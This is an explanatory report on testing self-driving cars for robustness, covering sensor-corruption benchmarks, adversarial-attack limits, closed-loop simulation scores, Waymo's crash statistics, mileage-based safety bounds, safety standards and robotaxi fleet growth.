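A car has to locate objects in three dimensions, which is harder than naming the main object in a photograph. As a first step, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to street scenes. But many failures of a car's sensors have no counterpart in a photograph. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Dong, Kang and colleagues designed 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar, again with five severities. They applied these corruptions to recordings from three driving datasets to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C.

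| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | Snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight |
| Sensor | 10 | Missing lidar points, interference from another lidar, camera noise |
| Motion | 3 | Fast-moving objects, blur, errors in correcting for the car's own movement |
| Object | 8 | Objects that are partly missing, stretched or rotated |
| Alignment | 2 | Sensors that point the wrong way or are out of step |

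The detector draws a three-dimensional box around each object. In KITTI-C, a box around a car counts as correct if the space it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the space the two cover together. Average precision, $AP$, then combines two things, how many of the detector's boxes are correct and how many of the real objects it finds, into a score out of 100. On nuScenes-C, *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains, researchers take the mean over ten classes of object. Dong and colleagues measure the loss as a share of the clean score:

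$$RCE = \frac{AP_{\text{clean}} - AP_{\text{corrupted}}}{AP_{\text{clean}}}$$

Across 24 detectors, the motion corruptions reduced performance the most, more than fog or snow. A lidar takes a moment to scan its surroundings, and the car moves in the meantime, so the software shifts the points to where they would have been if the car had stood still. If its estimate of the car's rotation is wrong by one degree, it misplaces an object 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres. Passengers can't see this kind of error, and it doesn't depend on the weather.

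Detectors that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to damaged images. Those that combined cameras and lidar held up best, but they traded off tolerance of bad images against tolerance of bad lidar data. Training on artificially varied data helped only a little. Dong and colleagues conclude that lidar is indispensable, but their evidence doesn't go that far, because the camera-only detectors were research models from 2023 or earlier. Tesla's current system might do considerably better.

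More recent detectors lose less of their score when the data is corrupted. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its combination of cameras and lidar scored 74.9 on clean nuScenes data and 68.5 on average across the corruptions, a loss of 8.5%. It kept 85.2% of its clean score with every camera switched off and 67.3% without lidar. These figures come from the detector's own developers.

Scores varied widely around the average. When lidar points went missing or two lidars interfered, the detector kept more than 99% of its score. On errors in motion correction, its published gain over an older detector was 9.1 points, or 21.7%, which implies a score of only about 51. That corruption is therefore still a serious problem three years after Dong and colleagues identified it. In bad weather, the new detector was only half a point better than the older one on average, and in snow it was 1.9 points worse.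 Combining sensors works best when one can make up for another, so it helps more with a dirty lens than with heavy snow, which degrades both sensors.

Several related benchmarks test different sensor setups. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) tests systems that combine cameras and lidar, and describes Robo3D as a test for systems that use only lidar. RoboBEV tests systems that build a bird's-eye view from cameras. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) notes that most such work has focused on cameras, and includes partly blocked radar as well as blocked cameras and lidar.

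Small differences between published scores mean little, because researchers run the tests in different ways. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) uses 21 of the nuScenes-C corruptions, while *MambaFusion* counts 20. It compares its own detector, tested at a single severity, with published results averaged over all five, and warns that the rankings are therefore only a rough guide. A carmaker would learn more from the results for each corruption than from the average. The method in *Repair Before You Fuse* improved the results for 11 of the 21 corruptions, and much of the gain came in strong sunlight and interference between lidars.

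### Rare objects and rare scenes

The best detectors now work well on familiar objects with an unfamiliar appearance, which is the mildest kind of unfamiliar situation. A detector built on *DINOv3* scored 65.6 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which shows the same classes of object under six kinds of shift in appearance.

Rare objects are harder to detect. In the nuScenes training data, cars make up 31% of the labelled objects and construction vehicles 0.7%. *MambaFusion* averaged 74.9 on clean data with working sensors, but it scored 90.1 on cars and 32.8 on construction vehicles. Scarcity may not be the only cause, because diggers, cranes and cement mixers also vary more in shape than cars do. The average doesn't show this weakness, which matters because robotaxis have already driven into construction zones.

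Even this test covers only labelled objects, and no list of classes can include everything that might turn up on a road. In many rare situations, the harder problem is deciding what to do. Waymo's dataset of rare driving scenes for end-to-end systems, released in 2025, tests that decision directly. The software receives recorded camera images and proposes a path, which is scored on how closely it matches paths that human raters considered good. More than one path can count as good, which suits situations such as a blocked lane. But the recording stays the same whatever the software chooses, so the test doesn't measure how a hesitant start would affect what happens a second later.

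Developers hope that vision-language models will handle such scenes because they contain knowledge about the world beyond driving. These models are hard to test because they can often answer a question about a picture without using the picture. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) therefore scores each model's loss in performance relative to how much the image had contributed to its answers. It also reports corruption errors for 49 corruptions. Qwen3-VL-30B did best on one set of questions, with 62.9% of the reference model's errors.

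That 62.9% can't be compared with DINOv3's 19.6, because it is measured against Gemma-3-12B, a much stronger reference model than AlexNet. Ranking the models by error rate also gives a different order from ranking them by how much they lose when the image is bad, so a developer's choice could depend on which score they used. The questions are general and don't test whether either model would recognise a flooded road in time to stop.

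### Letting the software drive

The tests so far are open-loop, meaning that the model's output does not affect its next input. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three path-predicting models on a full-size Audi at three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. The models did not steer the car, so the test could not show how their errors would affect its driving. On clean data, all three models predicted the path to within 0.08 metres on average. A ten-step attack moved the end of the predicted path by up to about eight metres, and it affected some models much more than others even though their clean scores were nearly identical.

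Each model received 97 numbers that described the car's speed, the lane and the ten nearest road users. The attacker could change any of these numbers by up to 0.05, without involving the cameras. A change of that size moves a nearby car by only five centimetres, but it can make a straight road look like a bend with a radius of 20 metres if the model measures the lane's curvature per metre, as is usual. An attacker would need access to the car's software to make these changes. The result shows that a model can predict paths accurately without being robust, but it doesn't show how far the Audi would have swerved, because a moving car receives new data many times a second and might have corrected the error or made it worse.

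Only a closed-loop test can settle that, and researchers usually run them in a simulator such as CARLA. The scoring that CARLA's public leaderboard has long used multiplies the share of the route completed, $R$, by a penalty for each violation:

$$\text{driving score} = R \times \prod_i p_i$$

The penalty factor is 0.8 for running a stop sign and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that completes the route but runs one stop sign scores 80 out of 100.

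This score can rank a dangerous car above a safer one. A car that completes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, while one that fails 40% of the way through and stops safely scores 40. The separate counts of collisions and violations are therefore more useful than the total. Bench2Drive, also built on CARLA, uses many short routes with one hazard on each. This makes it easier to see which situations a system can't handle, because a failure on one hazard doesn't prevent testing on the others.

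Researchers can also degrade the simulated sensors during the drive. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) cites a benchmark that generates corrupted driving sequences in CARLA. This approach comes closest to testing what a carmaker needs to know, which is whether the vehicle still drives safely in fog. But it is less realistic, because the streets, the other drivers and the fog are all artificial.

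### Does synthetic fog behave like real fog?

How well a fog test reflects driving in real fog depends on how researchers make the fog. In ImageNet-C, an algorithm draws a random cloud pattern over the photograph. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, which a flat pattern doesn't reproduce. Newer tests try to correct this, including one in *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) with 12 corruptions that account for the scene's three-dimensional shape.

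Lidar needs its own simulation of bad weather. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), simulated fog removes lidar points according to their distance and weakens the remaining returns. Rain removes points at random and shifts others slightly, and snow also adds points where there is nothing. Darkness changes only the camera images, because lidar provides its own light.

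Dong and colleagues report that their detectors' results in synthetic weather were consistent with results on real bad-weather data. This is the most direct support for synthetic tests, but it comes from the benchmark's creators. The consistency could also mean only that the same detectors do well in both. The simulation might rank two detectors correctly and still produce a badly wrong estimate of how many pedestrians each would miss in real fog.

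Datasets of real fog are small, and researchers usually record them in different cities and with different cars and sensors than the training data. If a detector does worse on them, the cause could be the fog or one of these other differences. ACDC partly solves this by matching each real street photograph taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness with a picture of roughly the same place in good conditions, but it covers only cameras.

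Simulated weather also tends to leave out the side effects of real weather. A snow filter puts flakes in the air, but it doesn't cover the lane markings or make other drivers slow down. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a real car can encounter bad weather and an unusual object at once, whereas their benchmark applies one corruption at a time. Synthetic tests are good for finding weak points and comparing designs, but a company can't use them to predict how often its cars will fail in a real winter.

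### Who is limited to eight brightness steps?

RobustBench's limits on pixel changes may also be unrealistic. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and others objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers often cited security to justify small limits without identifying an attacker who would have to obey them. Somebody who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite the paper as a proposal to change the research problem so that it applies better to the real world.

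The objection is strong for driving. The sticker in the earlier example changed 1% of an image's values by half the brightness range, or about 127 steps. That is 16 times the CIFAR-10 limit and 32 times the ImageNet limit. A high leaderboard rank is therefore not direct evidence that a model resists stickers. An attacker who could change the pixels directly would have simpler ways to cause a crash.

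*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues, by contrast, that the limit is too generous, because AutoAttack's changes of 8/255 are so strong that even simple software can detect nearly all of them. It also argues that the attack gets weaker as image resolution rises. The high detection rate may not hold for other attacks, since AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, and attacks that were have beaten many detectors.

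Defenders of small limits reply that these limits are useful for other reasons. The FAQ on RobustBench's website lists work in which robust networks transferred better to new tasks, were easier to interpret or resisted kinds of change they had not been trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already broken still made a network noticeably more stable under ordinary small changes, such as slight shifts in brightness.

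These replies justify the research, but not using its scores as evidence about road safety. A bad score is still useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a network, because if changes too faint to see can fool it, there is little reason to expect it to resist visible ones. A good score is less useful because it covers only faint changes.

Measuring the size of a change in several ways helps somewhat. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacks ten networks from the leaderboard under three such measures, and argues that this exposes failures that a single measure would miss. But no limit on pixel values accounts for the changing distances, angles and light in which a sticker has to work.

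### What a detection score leaves out

Detection benchmarks are closer to driving than RobustBench is, but they still omit most of the decisions a car has to make. The ten nuScenes classes are cars, trucks, buses, trailers, construction vehicles, pedestrians, motorcycles, bicycles, traffic cones and barriers. They don't include stop signs, so nuScenes-C can't measure failures to recognize stop signs, which most attack studies try to cause.

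The list also fits the recalls badly. Floodwater isn't one of the classes. Dong and colleagues do include missing lidar points where a puddle returned no echo, but only to test whether the detector still finds other objects. In the school-bus cases, a detector would get a full score for finding the bus even if the car then drove past it. A higher-scoring detector would probably not have helped with the school buses, and would have helped little with the flood, where the car had already detected the water.

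Averaging scores over distance is also a problem, because easy objects nearby raise a detector's average. *MambaFusion* scored 80.0 for objects within 20 metres, 68.5 between 20 and 30 metres, and 56.0 beyond that. Wang and colleagues' simulated car needed about 36 metres to stop gently from 35 miles per hour. To brake gently from that speed, a car would therefore have to detect objects in the range where *MambaFusion* scored lowest.

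The score also doesn't account for when errors occur or which objects they involve. Timing matters because a tracker can fill in scattered misses but not a long run of them. Missing a parked car behind the vehicle counts the same as missing a moving one ahead.

Detection scores are still useful, because a car can't plan around a pedestrian it hasn't detected. Dong and colleagues also found that detectors that scored better on clean data tended to score better on corrupted data. So a very low score is a good reason to keep a detector off the road, but even when the score is high, the tracker, the planner and the brakes still need to be tested.

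### A fixed test against an attacker who adapts

A fixed test of snow can stay useful for years because snow won't change in response to a new detector, but an attacker will look for whatever a fixed test leaves out. RobustBench's founders recognised this problem and, according to its website, consider evaluations designed around each defence valuable but too slow to standardise, so the leaderboard uses the same attacks on every defence and restricts the kinds of network it accepts. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a score that may be too high.

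A reported robust accuracy can therefore only be an upper bound. If $A$ is the set of attacks that researchers tried and $\Delta$ is the set of all permitted changes, then

$$\Pr\left[\text{no attack in } A \text{ succeeds}\right] \;\geq\; \Pr\left[\text{no change in } \Delta \text{ succeeds}\right]$$

The left side is the leaderboard score, and the right side is what the defender needs to know. Adding attacks to $A$ can lower the left side but never raise it.

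Reznik and colleagues recently retested robust ImageNet networks on 1,000 images, first with one strong gradient attack and then with AutoAttack. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of eleven of the networks by a further 2.3 to 6.0 points. One network led another by 2.4 points under the single attack and trailed it by 0.7 under AutoAttack, although a difference of 0.7 points on 1,000 images could be due to chance. A gap of a few points between the two tests is reassuring if AutoAttack comes close to the true worst case, but nobody can tell from the score how close it comes.

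Corruption benchmarks are even less suited to predicting attacks, because they report averages. If a vandal found a way to cause the motion errors, *MambaFusion*'s score of about 51 on them would matter more than its average of 68.5.

A more informative test would give skilled attackers a complete car for several weeks, let them learn from each failure, and count the attempts that changed how the car drove. The result would apply only to the version of the software tested. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after an update to a different part of the system, and an update could also introduce a weakness that the attackers had looked for and not found.

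## How much driving would prove a car safe, and what does an adversary do to the proof?

Another way to test a car is to let it drive on public roads and count the crashes. This tests the whole vehicle in real fog and among real drivers. But the worst crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous amount of driving, and the count covers only the conditions the cars happened to meet.

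### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a fleet has driven $n$ miles without a death, and let $r$ be the chance of a death in any one mile. If each mile is independent of the others, the probability of getting this far without a death is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $r$, the developer needs a distance that a fleet with rate $r$ would complete without a death only 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-rn} = 0.05$ gives

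$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock put that rate into the formula and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

The 95% means that a fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would pass the test one time in 20, not that the car is 95% likely to be safe. The minimum of 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths. By the same reasoning, a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles, and one with two deaths about 578 million.

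Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer. Let $H$ be the human rate and $A$ the fraction by which the car improves on it. For a test at 95% confidence that has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, Kalra and Paddock's formula comes to

$$n = \frac{1-A}{A^2}\cdot\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2}{H}$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to 95% and 80%. Because $A$ is squared, halving the improvement more than quadruples the driving. A 20% reduction in deaths takes 11 billion miles to demonstrate, and a 5% reduction takes 215 billion. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for commoner events as well.

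| What the driving should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last column suggests a shortcut, which is to count crashes instead of deaths. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND study, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from being fatal. He estimated that it would take about a million miles. This works only if driverless cars' crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes, but the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian shows how software can make a crash worse after the impact.

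### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the Google fleet that later became Waymo had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and it reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
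|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on few crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have been, which implies about three crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers.

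The comparison depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage for the counties where it operates, and removes freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. For injuries, it also corrects for the 32% of human injury crashes that aren't reported to police. This correction changes the result only modestly. If Waymo divides by 0.68, as the percentage suggests, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without it.

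The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, it counts both cars because its mileage total includes the miles both drove. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo vehicles in crashes per mile with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

Waymo's figures include crashes that other people caused. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

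Waymo has published peer-reviewed versions of the comparison. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second, at 56.7 million miles, found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims, which don't rely on police records, support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. The analysis found that bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers overall and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars.

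### An independent count

Waymo researchers took part in all of these studies. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narrative of every driverless-car crash reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, which excluded trivial scrapes that companies must report but ordinary drivers would ignore.

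They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

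The two analyses differ more on human drivers than on Waymo. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times Teoh and colleagues' figure of 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy districts. Teoh and colleagues do neither, and their area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. They also count fewer injury crashes for Waymo itself, 0.31 per million miles against 0.67, partly because they leave out the most minor ones. Waymo's rate is 76% below the human benchmark by their figures and 90% below it by Waymo's, a large reduction in both cases.

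*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, who objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Both analyses leave out freeways, but this only partly answers the objection, because 48% of Waymo's crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data happened on roads with limits of 25 or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

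Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Of the 64 Waymos that crashed, 31 were empty, and 81% of those 31 crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and airbag crashes have fallen by just as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer for the comparison as a whole, but it doesn't show how safe a passenger is.

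Liu also wants raw data from someone other than the company. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, Timothy Lee of Understanding AI replies that Waymo isn't withholding anything obvious about these crashes, though he would like outsiders to do more of the analysis. Missy Cummings of George Mason University points out that remote staff help the cars. Their help doesn't make the crash count wrong, but the count reflects the performance of the software and the staff together.

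These results don't generalize to other companies, most of which don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which had mileage for both Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco, found that Waymo crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers and Cruise crashed significantly more often.

### What the record shows about deaths

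News reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, killing a person in one of them and knocking that car into an empty Waymo, according to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026). A second fatal crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, and Zipper writes that Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either crash. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, police told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

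With so few events, the choice of units can reverse the conclusion. Zipper quotes Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, who divided Waymo's first 127 million miles by two deaths and got about 64 million miles per death, which is worse than the American average of about 80 million. But when two human drivers collide and one dies, the average counts that one death against the miles of both cars, while Waymo's two crashes count in full against Waymo's miles alone.

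Teoh and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's cars were in two that are publicly known. If Waymo's true rate matched the human one, its cars would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. This suggests that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile, but 6% just misses the usual 5% standard, and one more fatal crash would have raised it to 15%.

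Small numbers can also mislead in the other direction. Miller objects to a July 2026 report from Hunter College and Open Plans, which put Waymo's rate of fatal or serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only three crashes, one of them the San Francisco pile-up. With so few, the true ratio could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 4.4, even if the New York rate is exact.

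Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison of deaths will take around 2 billion miles. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace the total is about eight years away. Waymo also points to a simulation of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% in the role of the driver who had to respond. Such reconstructions can test situations that are too rare to wait for, but only ones that have already happened.

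### What mileage assumes

A crash rate is an average over conditions. Let $p(c)$ be the share of miles driven in condition $c$, such as dry daylight or heavy rain, and $q(c)$ the chance of a crash per mile in that condition. Then

$$r = \sum_c p(c)\,q(c)$$

Driving measures $r$ only for the mix of conditions the cars have driven in, so it can't show how dangerous a condition they never met would be. The cities in Waymo's figures get hardly any snow, so neither its record nor the benchmark shows how the cars would do in snow. Waymo can deal with snow by waiting, testing and expanding gradually, because the weather in a new city is roughly predictable.

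An attacker instead chooses the condition with the highest $q(c)$ and makes it common. Suppose that a certain pattern on a stop sign makes every car with the current software drive through without stopping, and that nothing like it has turned up by chance in 271.3 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, the cars meet such a pattern by chance less than once in 91 million miles, which takes them about five months to drive at 4 million miles a week. Even if every encounter injured someone, the pattern would raise Waymo's rate of injury crashes by less than 2%, so a safety engineer could reasonably ignore it.

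Suppose someone finds the pattern and puts copies on 20 signs, each of which the robotaxi fleet passes 50 times a day, for a total of 1,000 encounters a day. If one encounter in 100 causes an injury crash, there would be ten a day. The fleet normally has one every two or three days, and human drivers would have about two a day over the same distance. The cars would have gone from much safer than human drivers to about five times as dangerous, with no change to the software and after 271 million miles of good evidence that they were safe.

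The numbers of signs, passes and injuries are invented, and nobody has publicly shown such a pattern working against a robotaxi. The operator would also probably notice the attack within hours and withdraw the cars. But ten times as much driving beforehand would only have lowered the limit on chance encounters tenfold, without making the attack any less dangerous.

Recorded attacks that caused serious harm have been rare so far, but that could change suddenly if somebody published a pattern that worked. Kalra and Paddock already named cyberattacks as a new crash risk in 2016, though their formulas have no term for them.

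### New software, old miles

Waymo's figures combine crashes from all its software versions. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since nobody can be sure the new version is as safe as the old one. The update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses is an example of this risk.

Resetting the mileage count for each new software version would be less of a problem than it seems for injuries, but a much bigger one for deaths. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every four weeks, or every 16 million miles at its current pace. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars about 11, so four weeks is more than enough to confirm that a new version still causes fewer injuries. But driving 16 million miles without a death would only show that the death rate is below 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the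 human average. Waymo would replace the software many times before it had driven enough miles to show a lower rate.

Even within one version, the formulas assume that failures are independent, but a fleet's failures often aren't. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections.

If failures come in groups of $m$, the groups are $m$ times rarer than the individual failures, so a fleet can drive much further before it meets the first one. The zero-failure bound becomes

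$$n = \frac{m \ln 20}{r}$$

If deaths came ten at a time, ruling out the average American death rate would take 2.75 billion miles instead of 275 million. Attacks could cause very many deaths at once, because the cars share their weak points. Shared software also means that one fix can protect every car, and what one car encounters can improve them all. Whether a shared weakness does more harm than the separate mistakes of human drivers therefore depends heavily on how quickly the operator detects the problem and stops the cars.

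### Arguing for safety instead of waiting for it

Developers can't drive long enough to prove every claim in advance, so they also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. Waymo applies its acceptance criteria to each new software release before deployment, then uses crash statistics to check whether the process worked. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described comparisons with human drivers as only one of the company's many methods.

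A safety case can cover an attack that has never happened. The developer might claim that an altered stop sign won't lead to a crash, and support this with four narrower claims: the map contains permanent signs, the sign reader resists white-box attacks designed around the whole car, a separate check brakes for crossing traffic, and the operations centre withdraws cars from a junction after the second unexplained error there. An outsider can challenge each of these, for instance by pointing out that the map won't help with a temporary sign.

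Four documents shape what such a case contains. They treat attacks on perception quite differently.

| Document | What it asks of the developer | Attacks on machine-learning perception |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Find conditions in which the car behaves dangerously although nothing is broken | Leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Justify the data, training and testing of AI components | Covers robustness, but is not a security standard |
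| UL 4600 (2020) | Make a complete safety case and have it independently assessed | Expects the case to deal with security, without setting a pass mark |
| UN Regulation 155 (2021) | Manage cybersecurity risks throughout the vehicle's life | Lists tampering with what a sensor measures, but not adversarial examples |

ISO 21448 is the standard closest to this report's idea of natural robustness. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Under it, developers are supposed to look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an odd object, and reduce the number of dangerous ones they haven't discovered. Snow on a stop sign clearly falls under this standard, but a company might leave white tape that produces the same image to its security team, because the tape is a deliberate attack.

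The rules that team works with mainly cover a car's electronics. UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to assess threats, reduce them and watch for attacks before it can sell a vehicle type in countries that apply the rule. Most of the threats it lists involve communications, software updates and access to onboard systems. Its example of sensor tampering is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a public sign doesn't touch the car, but a careful manufacturer could still include it under the general duty to assess risks. The regulation doesn't bind Waymo's American service because the United States doesn't apply it.

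UL 4600, for which Koopman was the lead author, comes nearest to closing the gap because it requires one argument for the whole system and gives long lists of hazards that developers may have overlooked. But developers still decide how strong an attacker to assume, so a company could conform with a weak threat model if the assessor accepted it. ISO/PAS 8800 adds detail about neural networks, but no document can supply the missing measurement, a bound on how well an adaptive attacker would do against a complete car.

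Anyone who can read a safety case can therefore see its assumptions about attackers. Waymo has published its acceptance criteria, but outsiders would also need the evidence behind the case, including the results of any attacks the company tried on its own cars.

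## Robotaxis already carry passengers, so what does robustness still hold back?

In a 2017 MIT Technology Review article, a science writer predicted that makers of self-driving cars would find attackers a far harder problem than navigation or avoiding collisions. He expected ordinary hacking as well as adversarial examples, which researchers had used the year before to defeat face recognition with patterned glasses frames. He thought bored teenagers or people who had lost driving jobs might attack robotaxis, for example by dazzling them with a laser pointer, and that only a few accidents would be enough to stop the deployment of driverless vehicles.

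He compared the cars with email and online shops, which attracted few attackers until they had grown. The comparison is a good reason not to be reassured by a lack of early attacks, but it works against his prediction. By his own account, spam took decades to control and hackers still find security holes in Windows, yet people kept using both email and Windows throughout.

Dede and colleagues were more careful in 2021. They wrote that work on attacks against the AI in cars had not gone beyond theory and controlled experiments, but warned that wider deployment could quickly change this. They also called the lack of expertise in AI security a major barrier to building secure cars, but they didn't predict that attacks would halt deployment. The American standards agency NIST reported in its slides *Robust AI for ADS* (2023) that industry had asked it for standards for defending against adversarial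 AI. The slides also cite a finding by NHTSA that automated cars had a worse safety record than human drivers over the same distance, although Waymo's record now suggests that its cars are safer than human drivers.

### Half a million rides a week

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It operates in 15 cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) uses Bloomberg figures to put the fleet at 3,800 cars or more. More than half of the cars are in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

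Tesla is smaller but growing quickly. It runs robotaxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and in the Bay Area with a safety supervisor aboard, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). About 1,307 of its robotaxis are registered in Texas, including some 573 Cybercabs, which are two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox, owned by Amazon, has carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas. It started in Santa Monica in November 2026, but only employees and their friends and families can ride there so far. The public will have to wait until 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026).

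The Chinese company Baidu (2026) reports that its Apollo Go service has reached 30 cities worldwide and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter. That compares with Waymo's 33 million miles in California alone, and Baidu's total may include driving with a safety operator aboard. Some of the 30 cities, such as London, are still test sites. Baidu's rival Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and planned to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to am730's *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*.

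The figures for Waymo, Tesla in Texas and Pony.ai add up to about 7,900 cars. Goldman Sachs put the world's commercial fleet at roughly 7,000 in 2025, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). The 2017 prediction has therefore failed so far. A crash helped end Cruise's service, but no attacker caused it, and the other companies kept expanding.

### How operators cope with networks that make mistakes

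None of these companies has shown that its networks can't be fooled. They rely on other measures to keep a network's mistake from becoming a crash.

Waymo uses several kinds of sensor, so that lidar can still measure the distance to a truck when low sun blinds a camera. If a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle once in 100 times, and their misses are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 times. But if one camera miss in ten comes from something that also blinds the lidar, such as heavy snow, both miss it at least once in 1,000. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will miss fewer obstacles, but it will also brake for more false alarms, and an attacker can make it stop by fooling only one sensor. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, an attacker can hide one by fooling either sensor. Extra sensors also make every car more expensive, and they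 don't help it decide what to do about an obstacle it has already detected.

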